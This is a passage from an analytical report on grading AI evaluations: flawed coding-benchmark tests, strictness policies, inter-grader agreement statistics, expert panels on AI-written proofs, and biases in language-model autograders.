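These flaws could make the gap between tests and maintainers look too large, because maintainers might have accepted some of the changes that failed. In a small check of this, the March 2026 study had maintainers look at changes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and they found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one. But the researchers had not chosen those tasks at random. As an extreme case, suppose that 16% of the study's tasks were flawed and that the tests rejected perfect solutions from every model on all of them.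 The corrected acceptance rate would then rise by about 16 points, but on the central estimate it would still be 8 points below the test score.

So false negatives probably explain only a small part of the gap. The two findings are compatible, since a test can fail good code because of a function's name and pass code that no maintainer would merge.

Narrow tests lower some models' scores more than others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning identified the software version that had introduced it. Stricter tests like these can therefore favor models that memorized the original code during training.

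OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but retracted that recommendation five months later after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated these and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, which led to a count of 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The true share may be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

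This audit found that many tests were too strict, but some checked so little of the requested feature that incomplete work could pass. The engineers chose insufficient checking as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. An assessor who only looked into failures would miss these cases.

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that score passed at least a third of the broken ones, because the tests were too lenient or because it guessed or remembered a missing detail. Datacurve's false-negative rate of 24% also can't hold for every model, because even a perfect one would then score only 76%.

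*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) criticizes OpenAI for publishing the findings of its audit but not its verdicts on individual tasks. Without those verdicts, nobody else can recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone. The paper recommends that every leaderboard publish the results of such audits, along with a second score on the cleaner subset of tasks. Comparing the two scores would also show whether the flawed tasks change the models' ranking or only their scores.

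### One exam under two marking policies

Assessors can change an autograder's strictness by rewriting a few sentences of its instructions. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, tried this on 28 students' answers to seven open-ended questions from an undergraduate exam. Six language models marked the answers using the same rubric under two policies. The strict policy required explicit evidence and complete justification. The liberal policy gave credit for valid mathematical ideas even if the notation or wording was imperfect.

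The researchers compared each model's total marks with those of human graders. The table gives the average error in points, followed by the correlation, which is 1 if the model's marks rise and fall exactly in line with the human marks and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Model grader | Error, strict | Error, liberal | Correlation, strict | Correlation, liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 12.7 | 8.0 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
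| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.5 | 8.2 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended | 14.7 | 11.8 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The liberal policy reduced the error for each of the six models by 3–5 points. The remaining errors are large, given that the human totals spanned only about 30 points from the weakest student to the strongest.

However, the liberal policy didn't reliably make the models better at telling strong students from weak ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended, the error fell by more than a third, but the correlation also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. Error and correlation measure different things. If a grader takes ten points too many from every student, adding ten points to every mark removes the error but leaves the ranking unchanged. With only 28 students, the fall in correlation could easily be due to chance. Still, checking whether a model exceeds a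 threshold requires marks at the right level, while comparing two models requires the right order, and a change in strictness may help with only one of these.

There are two reasons not to conclude that liberal marking is more accurate in general. First, Sapkota and Murshed added the liberal policy after a first round of grading had looked too harsh, so it was likely to bring the marks closer to the human ones. Second, the study measured accuracy against a single set of human marks. If those graders were generous, a generous model would look more accurate than a strict one that had followed the rubric better. The researchers describe the policies as two interpretations of partial credit.

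### What the work has to be good enough for

Whether a rejection is an error depends on what the work is for. An assessor could ask whether the output is usable as it stands, is usable after small repairs, or would help a novice.

The first of these bars makes sense if nobody will check the work before using it. For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues asked maintainers to divide each task's criteria into "blockers", which would stop them from merging a change, and non-blockers, such as minor style issues. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. In one task, models had to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of longer warnings but sent the remaining lines directly to the same output. The program behaves correctly, but it could go wrong if someone later changes where the function sends its warnings, so the maintainer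 made this requirement a blocker. Failing the solution is reasonable for a project that people will maintain for years, but it would be a false negative for someone who only wants to run the program once.

The benchmark's makers test each rubric for both errors before using it. Each task's writer produces a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and tries to get it accepted, then produces a valid but unusual one to see whether the rubric rejects it. Assessors could do the same with a rubric for a laboratory plan.

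Stricter grading can change the gap between models as well as their scores. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) added 43% more blocking criteria and used larger tasks than the earlier version. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest score on both versions, fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The gap between them grew from about 10 points to 28. Some of this change is due to the harder tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stricter grading.

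The second bar, usable after small repairs, suits an expert who works alongside the model. In the August 2025 experiment, the code that passed the tests was unusable as it stood, but repairing it would have taken about a third of the time the original developers spent on the task. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the assessor is measuring independent work or help for a professional.

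Scores can stay low even when the pass mark is lowered in this way. The maintainers in the March 2026 study also estimated, as a percentage, how close each change was to being mergeable. About 85% of the known-good human changes were rated above 80%. When the researchers counted any change above 80% as a success, the models' corrected scores were still only about half of their test scores. This suggests that the maintainers' objections were not just about finishing touches.

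On larger jobs, AI systems can score much lower when graded only on finished work than when given credit for partly correct work. In *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, Faisal (2026) reports that, at a simulated software company, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that check for a fix but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments.

The third bar matters most when the worry is misuse, and it isn't lower than the other two on every criterion. A novice might be unable to make a repair that an expert would find trivial, so the grader should be stricter on the essential steps than for an expert user. But someone who wants to cause harm doesn't need tidy code or good documentation, and a grader who deducts points for their absence will understate the danger. A single strictness setting can't do both, so the assessors have to decide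 for each criterion which faults would actually stop the user.

Evaluators should also consider whether false positives or false negatives would do more harm. When the score is used to decide on safeguards, it is reasonable to accept more false positives and treat the result as an upper bound. The same lenient score would be misleading in an advertisement for a coding assistant.

Real reviewers may also change their standards over time. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects' merge rates fell for some kinds of AI-written changes, and suggested stricter review as one possible reason. If reviewers did become stricter, a model could get a lower acceptance rate this year than last for identical work.

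### Marking human work to the same bar

A model's score means little unless we know what a competent person would score under the same grading. In the March 2026 study, the models scored 23%, while human-written changes that the projects had merged scored only 68%. Without the human score, a reader would have compared the models' 23% with 100%.

Ordinary project data show the same thing. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that projects merged 57% of the changes that AI agents proposed to improve performance, and 65% of those that humans proposed. The agents did nearly nine-tenths as well as the humans, although the 57% suggests a high failure rate when taken alone. Even this comparison may be unequal, because the median merged AI-written change went in within about two minutes, while the median human one took more than two and a half hours. Either somebody had already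 checked the AI-written code before proposing it or the reviewers looked at it less closely, and we can't tell which from the merge rates.

On SWE-bench Verified, the original human changes pass 100% of the tests. That isn't a fair human baseline, because the tests were part of the same changes. Another good developer who saw only the task description couldn't know, for example, that the tests require a function to be called `get_annotation`, and would fail for the same reason as a model. A fair baseline would come from people who attempt the tasks with the same information as the models.

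Marking experts and models equally strictly is especially important when a human score serves as a threshold for safeguards, like the 54% that OpenAI set for its open-ended protocol questions. Suppose, for illustration, that lenient graders had accepted all of the experts' good answers, while a stricter autograder had rejected a quarter of the model's good answers. A model as capable as the experts would then have scored about 40%, and the assessors would have concluded that it was well below expert level.

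The obvious remedy is to mix human and model answers and have the same graders mark them under the same instructions, without knowing who wrote each one. The maintainers' study did this, but the human changes were already part of the projects, so the maintainers may have recognized some of them. If that made them more likely to accept those changes, the human baseline was too high, which made the models' corrected scores too low.

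Blind marking also can't correct for unequal working conditions. The developers who wrote the original changes could discuss them with reviewers and revise them before merging, while each model had to submit its first attempt.

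## How closely do graders agree with one another?

Graders sometimes reach different verdicts on the same answer, even when they grade blind and follow identical instructions. Assessors usually report agreement as a percentage, which can make graders look more consistent than they are.

### Three measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the simplest measure:

*agreement = answers on which both graders give the same verdict ÷ all answers*

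Two graders can agree on most answers overall but disagree on most of the answers that either one passes. Suppose they mark the same 100 answers to a hard task, each passes 10, and they agree on 90. Then they both passed the same 5, both failed 85, and each passed 5 that the other failed. They agreed on only a third of the 15 answers that at least one of them passed.

Most of the 90% comes from the fact that nearly everything fails. If each grader had picked 10 answers to pass at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because both would fail an answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would pass it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

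*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Researchers who compare an autograder with an expert often use macro F1, which is based on an F1 score for each possible verdict. For "pass", precision is the share of the autograder's passes that the expert also passed, and recall is the share of the expert's passes that the autograder also passed.

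*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. In the example, F1 is 0.50 for "pass" and 0.94 for "fail", which gives a macro F1 of 0.72.

The table shows three pairs of graders who all agree on 90% of answers.

| Pair of graders | Agreement | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each passes 50% of answers | 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
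| Each passes 10% of answers | 90% | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| One passes 10%, the other fails everything | 90% | 0 | 0.47 |

The last grader could be a program that never reads the answers. Its lack of skill is obvious from its kappa, but someone who didn't know that a macro F1 of 0.47 requires no skill might mistake that score for moderate success.

When passes are rare, a few disagreements lower kappa sharply, so a kappa from a test that most answers fail is hard to compare with one from a test that half of them pass.

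The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be just as large in practice. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three language models sorted grading criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones. The models agreed 80% of the time, but they would have agreed 65% of the time by chance, so a version of kappa for more than two graders was only about 0.43.

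### How often experts agree

That study mainly examined disagreement among doctors. HealthBench's developers had asked 186 doctors to judge whether replies to health questions met particular criteria. The data contain 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and a rough calculation puts kappa at about 0.36. The cases cover only 34 general criteria, so agreement may differ on criteria written for a single conversation.

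Differences between individual doctors, such as how strictly they graded, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, and neither the doctors' apparent specialties nor the benchmark's topic labels accounted for much of it. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven doctors with unusual marking patterns, the rate of disagreement fell by just 0.06 percentage points.

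The doctors' disagreements varied mainly from case to case, so they would mostly cancel out over the thousands of verdicts in a large test. If the doctors had differed mainly in strictness, a model's average score would depend on who marked it. Even case-by-case disagreements would not cancel out in an assessment with five plans and a pass threshold, where one disputed criterion can change the result.

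In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test built on tasks from 44 occupations, professionals compared pieces of work such as legal briefs without knowing whether a model or a human had produced them. Two professionals gave the same verdict 71% of the time. With only two equally popular options, that rate of agreement would give a kappa of 0.42.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reports much higher agreement, about 94%, among people judging whether AI agents' work on freelance projects was at least as good as a professional's. But the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects. If each evaluator accepted 3% of the work, chance alone would produce about 94% agreement, and kappa would be close to zero. If each accepted 5%, kappa would be about 0.4. The 94% supports the finding that nearly all the work failed, but it is weak evidence that evaluators agreed on which few pieces succeeded.

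### How often autograders agree with experts

On HealthBench, the autograder GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 when compared with doctors. Doctors scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the topic. By this measure, the autograder agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another. GDPval's autograder agreed with professionals 66% of the time, slightly less than the 71% agreement between two professionals.

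To test autograders for PaperBench, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, a separate set of partial replications of five machine-learning papers. They marked every rubric item by hand and treated these marks as correct. The best-value autograder, o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.83 and cost $66 per paper. Its F1 is higher than the HealthBench figure, but this doesn't show that o3-mini is a better grader than GPT-4.1, because it is probably easier to judge whether code implements a stated method than whether a reply to a worried patient is suitably cautious. Five papers are also a small sample, even if each has many rubric items.

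Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, studied longer and less constrained answers. Three AI research agents each wrote reports on 101 questions, on topics from history to consumer products. Nine human annotators and three autograders marked the 303 reports against detailed rubrics, rating each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Agreement between humans and autograders, measured by macro F1, was only 0.53–0.57 on this scale, but 0.72–0.76 when the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

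The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Adding short examples to the criteria raised the two-level agreement figures by 1–3 points. Having a language model rewrite and expand the criteria lowered those figures by 19–22 points, perhaps because the new wording changed what some criteria required.

### Does partial credit make grading less reliable?

Agreement rises by about 20 points when the same verdicts are regrouped into two levels. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones. But regrouping can raise agreement even if nobody judges more consistently, so the rise alone is not a strong reason to use only two levels.

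In an invented example, an expert and an autograder mark 100 criteria on three levels:

| Expert's verdict | Autograder: satisfied | Autograder: partially | Autograder: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Partially satisfied | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Not satisfied | 2 | 6 | 22 |

The two graders agree on 68 criteria, with a macro F1 of 0.61. Merging the two lower levels raises agreement to 80 criteria and macro F1 to 0.80. The merge hides the 12 disagreements in which one grader chose "partially satisfied" and the other "not satisfied", and it removes the middle level's low F1 from the average.

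The coarser two-level scale makes the graders' verdicts look much more consistent, but it moves their scores slightly further apart. With half a point for partial credit, the two graders' scores differ by an average of 0.18 points per criterion. On the two-level scale they differ by 0.20, because every remaining disagreement is a full point.

The 20 points show that the coarser scale hides disagreement. Partial credit may also add noise, since graders have to decide what counts as "partially", but the 20 points aren't evidence of that. To test whether it does, researchers could have one group of graders use three levels and another use two, then compare how closely the graders in each group agree on a report's total score. There is also little evidence on whether partial credit helps separate good reports from bad ones. Both scales rank the three agents in the same order, and the gap between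 first and last is 11 points with three levels and 13 with two.

### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Some disagreements between graders end once someone points out what one of them overlooked. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in proofs written by a model, and two mathematically trained experts reviewed them all and confirmed 26. In the other three cases, the judge had faulted a proof for leaving out cube numbers, which the published proof it used for comparison covered, but the proposition concerned only squares. The judge was mistaken in these cases, because no reasonable standard of rigor would make a proof wrong for that omission.

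In other disagreements, both graders have read the answer correctly and know the relevant facts, but they differ on how much the answer must include. On the alkaline phosphatase plan, one expert might insist on a separate control with fresh enzyme, while another might think an experienced student would run one anyway. They may agree on a mark after discussion, but neither has made a mistake that the other could point out.

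Medicine has many examples of trained people disagreeing. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but 48% of the time for borderline cases. In another, pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis 53% of the time. Some disagreement between graders may therefore arise because individual graders are inconsistent. Nobody can estimate how common this is on HealthBench, because no doctor graded the same case twice.

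In the HealthBench data, doctors disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or left out information, 13.4% when the medical question itself had no settled answer, and 13.2% when there was neither kind of uncertainty. Perhaps doctors can agree that a reply should admit the evidence is unsettled, but may guess differently when a patient's history is missing. Assessors could reduce this kind of disagreement by writing fuller tasks, but probably not by much, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

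### What agreement with a human can prove

Human disagreement also limits what a comparison with one expert can show about an autograder. Suppose every answer has a correct verdict and each expert gets 10% of them wrong, independently of other experts. Two experts will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of answers. A perfect autograder will agree with one expert on only 90%, because the expert is wrong about the rest. An autograder as accurate as the experts will agree on 82%, so a reader who treats the expert's marks as the truth will think it is wrong on 18% of answers when it is really wrong on 10%.

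Higher agreement does not always mean a more accurate autograder. An autograder that had learned to repeat an expert's mistakes could agree with the expert on every answer, yet it would be less accurate than a perfect autograder, which would disagree with the expert on those mistakes. Comparing the autograder with the majority verdict of three experts helps, as long as their mistakes are independent. If each expert were wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, so a perfect autograder could agree with it 97% of the time. This comparison is rarely possible on HealthBench, because 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, and there is no majority when two graders disagree.

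Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 mostly reflects disagreement among doctors, not a weakness of the autograder. That is plausible, but matching the human level doesn't prove it. Doctors disagree mostly on borderline cases. An autograder could have the same overall score while making some of its mistakes on cases that every doctor finds easy, which would be much more worrying. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest checking how autograders perform on cases where doctors disagree, but checking the cases where all the doctors agree would be at least as useful.

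When competent experts disagree because they have different standards, an autograder has no correct grade to match. Its measured accuracy then depends on whose grades the researchers used, as with the mathematics exam.

### The First Proof problems

Grading can depend on expert judgment even in mathematics, where graders might seem to have less room to differ because a proof is either valid or not. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, which contains ten research problems that they had solved but whose solutions they had not yet put online. They invited anyone to try the problems with AI before they released the solutions on 13 February. They set no formal grading scheme, and an expert had to read each attempt because a problem can have several valid proofs.

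OpenAI first believed that its model's proof for Problem 2 was probably correct. It had changed its mind by 20 February, after the organizers published comments and other mathematicians examined the proof, according to *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). It thought that five other proofs had a high chance of being correct, and several more were still under review.

The organizers' comments show how a reader can miss the error in a wrong proof on a first reading. In their own trials on Problem 2, a publicly available model correctly reduced the problem to its key step, then relied on a supposedly standard result that is never true. On Problem 8, Abouzaid could tell in advance that one model's argument had to contain a gap, but found the error only after reading carefully.

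Graders disagreed in a different way over another attempt at Problem 8, by Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three outside specialists judged the proof correct before the deadline. A mathematician inside the company had reservations, so the team asked for more opinions. Five of seven experts accepted the proof, and two considered it incomplete because one step needed more detail. Feng and colleagues concluded that all seven essentially agreed about the mathematics but differed over whether the proof was "publishable after minor revisions", the team's definition of correct.

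Longer scrutiny corrected a verdict on Problem 2. On Problem 8, it split a verdict that had been unanimous, and the team would have reported perfect agreement if it had stopped after three experts. Further checking might never settle that disagreement unless someone defines how much detail a correct proof needs.

Graders disagreed even more in a later study, *RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). At least three mathematicians judged each proof without knowing which system had written it. This blinding mattered because the researchers were also testing their own system. Of Aletheia's six proofs, the panel unanimously accepted five and split on one, which matches Google's own assessment. Of ten proofs that the paper attributes to a model called GPT-5.2R, the panel unanimously accepted three, unanimously rejected three and split on four.

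For a second set of ten problems in June 2026, the organizers replaced this informal process with one modelled on journal review. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirty experts met to assess 39 solutions from four AI systems, with two or three referees per solution. Referees could rate a solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

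Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organizers told them to call a revision minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to repair the error without checking the repair themselves. The organizers also ruled that referees could not grade a correct, comprehensible proof below "minor revisions" because of bad writing or poor citations.

Under these rules, the disagreements the editors describe didn't affect whether a solution passed. One referee called a solution to the first problem essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions, which are both passing verdicts. For a solution to the eighth problem, the referees debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject it, and either would have been a fail. The referees were in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions, which may have made their verdicts more similar.

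Zhao and colleagues had their own invited experts grade the same four systems with the same definition of a pass, but got different results. Both panels apparently graded the same outputs, since the costs of the runs match to the dollar.

| AI system | Passes from First Proof's referees | Passes from the later panel |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 7 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 | 3 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 3 |
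| Princeton Momus | 1 | 1 |

The first panel put the top three systems within one problem of each other, while the second gave ProofCouncil more than twice as many passes as the next-best system. The results may have differed because the second panel was harsher about missing citations, which the first panel had strongly criticized in several proofs but still passed them. Agreement within one panel therefore does not show that another panel would give the same scores.

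### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians can avoid most of this by writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which a small program checks every step against the rules of logic. If the program accepts the proof, the stated theorem follows, so the result doesn't depend on a human reader's attention or patience. Zhao and colleagues also used this method, on 300 problems that mathematicians had already solved, and their system produced valid Lean proofs for 213 of them. No panel had to vote on whether a proof was valid. The researchers only had to exclude proofs that contained placeholders for missing steps or added assumptions.

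Lean can verify a proof, but people have to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended question. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a dispute of this kind over a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The wording on the website that collects his problems was vague, and an AI system proved one version of it. Users of the site's forum decided that Erdős had probably meant a stronger version and counted the result as partial. In January 2026, the person who had prompted the first proof asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to the stronger version, and mathematicians then accepted the problem as solved.

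## What mistakes do language-model graders make, and can they be corrected?

Most expert work has no formal checker like Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs, so assessors who can't pay experts to read every answer use language models as graders. Some of a grader's mistakes are random and mostly cancel out over many answers. Others push scores in one direction, and grading more answers with the same model doesn't remove them. Assessors can correct for these only if experts have graded some of the answers too.

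### How an autograder works

The assessors send a language model the task, the answer, the rubric and instructions, perhaps with a reference solution or a few answers that experts have already marked. The model returns a verdict or a score, usually with a short explanation. For the alkaline phosphatase plan, the assessors could send all five criteria in one request or send each criterion separately.

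*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software that works in the second way. If three models mark five criteria, the software makes 15 separate requests. Each verdict is "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", and the assessors choose how to treat "cannot assess". Suppose the autograder can't assess the control in the assay plan, which is worth 2 of the 10 points, and the plan meets every other criterion. The plan scores 100% if the software skips that criterion and 80% if the software counts it as zero.

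The assessors also choose how to combine several autograders' votes. If three of them each accept 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent, the rule has a large effect on strictness:

| Rule for accepting an answer | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All three must accept it | 73% | 0.1% |
| Two of the three must accept it | 97% | 3% |
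| One is enough | 99.9% | 27% |

The majority rule looks excellent here only because the mistakes are independent. Taking the median of several runs of one model evens out chance variation but not the model's biases, which appear in every run.

Marked examples can help a little. Rao and Callison-Burch tested an autograder on 819 verdicts about students' chemistry answers. Its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7% when they added five marked examples to its instructions. Although 54 verdicts improved, 32 got worse.

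The choice of grader model can matter more. Rao and Callison-Burch had two autograders apply the same rubrics to reports from OpenAI's research agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an average score of 0.62, and Gemini 3 Flash gave 0.77. Both ranked the three agents in the study in the same order, but with a pass threshold of 0.7, OpenAI's agent would have failed under Claude and passed under Gemini.

### One rubric or separate criteria?

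The main argument for grading each criterion in a separate request is that a strong impression on one criterion can influence the verdicts on others. For example, a grader that rates the explanation of EDTA highly may be too generous about the control. Separate verdicts also let assessors see which criteria the autograder grades badly.

RAND's study supports the opposite conclusion. Dev and colleagues tested five grading methods on four sets of answers that experts had already scored: 235 school essays, 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests, answers to 48 specialist biology questions, and records of AI agents attempting computational biology tasks. The simplest method put the whole rubric in one request. Two others split up the criteria, one by having a model turn a general rubric into weighted subcriteria, and the other by marking each item on the experts' own list separately. In the fourth,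 a model rewrote the rubric in more detail. In the fifth, software used artificial examples to tune the instructions.

The table shows the average distance between GPT-4.1's score and the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale. For the essays and harmful requests, the "split" column refers to subcriteria that a model wrote. For the two biology sets, it refers to the experts' list.

| Answers | One plain rubric | Split criteria | Rewritten rubric | Tuned instructions |
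|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| Harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| Biology questions | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| Agents' biology tasks | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 |

The plain rubric was best or close to best on every set. Dev and colleagues' headline result is that it cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but this is relative to weaker autograders, not the other four methods. On the harmful requests, for example, the error fell from 34.6% with Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading, to 9.8% with GPT-4.1. Prometheus also used a single plain rubric, so the 25-point drop measures the benefit of a better model.

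The evidence against separate criteria is also weaker than it looks. The large loss on the harmful requests came from subcriteria that a model had invented. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that agreement with humans fell when a model rewrote their criteria. Marking the experts' own items one at a time did no clear harm on the biology questions. It reduced the error for the three smaller models, in one case from 26.3% to 15.5%, and increased it slightly for the two larger ones. With 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance.

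A plain rubric is therefore a sensible starting point, and it is worth comparing with a list of criteria that experts wrote separately. The study used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, their smaller versions and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Current models may handle long rubrics better, which would favor the single request, but we can't tell from these results.

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with non-expert human markers. Three administrative assistants marked the essays, and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology marked the biology answers. Measured against the experts' scores, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the administrative assistants' on the essays and 1.5 points lower than the research assistants' on biology, where the difference was not statistically significant. These results support using an autograder in place of untrained markers, but they provide little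 evidence about replacing the experts.

### Machine-written text over expert text

In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), researchers at Meta tested whether autograders recognize good writing. They selected published papers for quality, removed one section from each, and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then compared the original and the replacement in both orders, to cancel out any preference for whichever came first. They preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which one judged.

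Rubrics made the result more extreme. When GPT-5.6 wrote instructions for generating a rubric for each section, the machine-written version scored higher every time. These rubrics tended to list the paper's claims, methods and results. A model that summarizes the whole paper in its introduction meets more of those criteria than an author who leaves the details for later. Longer answers score higher on HealthBench for a similar reason, but here both texts were about the same length.

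The researchers assumed that the originals were better and did not have independent readers compare the two versions, so the percentages aren't error rates. If experts would have chosen the machine's version in 30% of cases, an autograder that chose it 63.5% of the time would still be biased, but by 33.5 percentage points rather than 63.5.

The researchers then had another model repeatedly revise the rubric instructions to make the human originals score higher. On five papers held back for checking, the average gap went from 4.2 points in favor of the machine text to 2.8 points in favor of the human text. The new rubrics rewarded concision and keeping to the section's purpose. Because the procedure was designed to put the human text ahead, this result shows that a rubric can distinguish the two kinds of text, but not that it measures quality.

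Some further evidence suggests that the new rubrics reward something readers value. The researchers trained a small model on the rubrics, then compared sections that the trained and original models had written for the researchers' own papers, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained model's section in 16 of 18 comparisons. But these readers had invented the method, and they didn't compare the trained model's sections with the human text.

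### Do models favor their own answers?

In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe describes self-preference as a grader's tendency to favor its own responses, which is different from a preference for machine-written text. Self-preference alone can't explain Meta's result, because the comparisons included autograders that judged another developer's model.

Self-preference is hard to measure. A model's own answers might really be better, and some models give higher marks to everyone. One solution is to have two models mark each other's answers as well as their own, as in this invented example:

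| | Answers by model A | Answers by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark from A | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Average mark from B | 6.0 | 6.0 |

If model A scores its own answers one point higher than model B's, while B gives both sets the same score, the disagreement suggests self-preference. General generosity can't explain it, because a generous grader would raise both sets of scores equally. But the scores don't show which model favors its own answers. Either A overrates its answers, or A's answers are one point better and B overrates its own. Only scores from experts could show which explanation is right.

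*Aligning Autoresearch* compares two graders on text written by one of them. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, wrote sections of papers, and both it and GPT-5.6 marked them against the human originals. With the improved rubrics, GPT-5.6 scored the human sections 1.79 points higher on the held-out papers, while Muse Spark scored them 1.35 points higher. Self-preference would produce a difference in this direction, but the two margins were nearly equal (2.49 and 2.51 points) when the rubrics' author had seen the human original. Muse Spark may also be worse at telling human and machine writing apart, and the comparison can't rule this out because it included no text by GPT-5.6. The evidence for self-preference is therefore weak, but it is still prudent to avoid using one of the competing models as the only grader.

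### Marks pulled towards the middle

Autograders also tend to avoid the ends of the scale. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities (*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, 2026). The assignments already had official marks out of 100 and, according to the University of Cambridge, came from only 125 students. For each model, the researchers used 153 assignments to choose the best of 27 sets of instructions, then tested that set on the other 608.

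The average error, across all three universities, depended heavily on the mark that the human had given:

| Human mark | Average machine error |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 11.6 points too high |
| 50–59 | 2.9 points too high |
| 60–64 | 1.7 points too low |
| 65–69 | 3.9 points too low |
| 70 and above | 11.9 points too low |

An assessor who applied a pass threshold of 70 to the models' marks would fail much of the work that human markers thought excellent. When human markers put two assignments 10 points apart, the models' marks differed by only 2.5–3 points on average.

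Part of this pattern would also appear with a second human marker. An essay with an unusually high mark probably had some luck with its marker, so another marker would tend to place it closer to the average. If two markers have the same spread of marks and a correlation of 0.6, essays that one puts 12 points above average will, on average, get about 7 points above average from the other. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations of 0.47–0.93 between human markers of comparable work. But luck can't explain why the spread of the models' marks was only 46–83% of the spread of the human marks.

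Using a panel of three models didn't solve the problem. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. Averaging their grades gave no statistically significant improvement over the best single model at each university. The models also agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were least accurate. Agreement between autograders is therefore poor evidence that their grades are correct.

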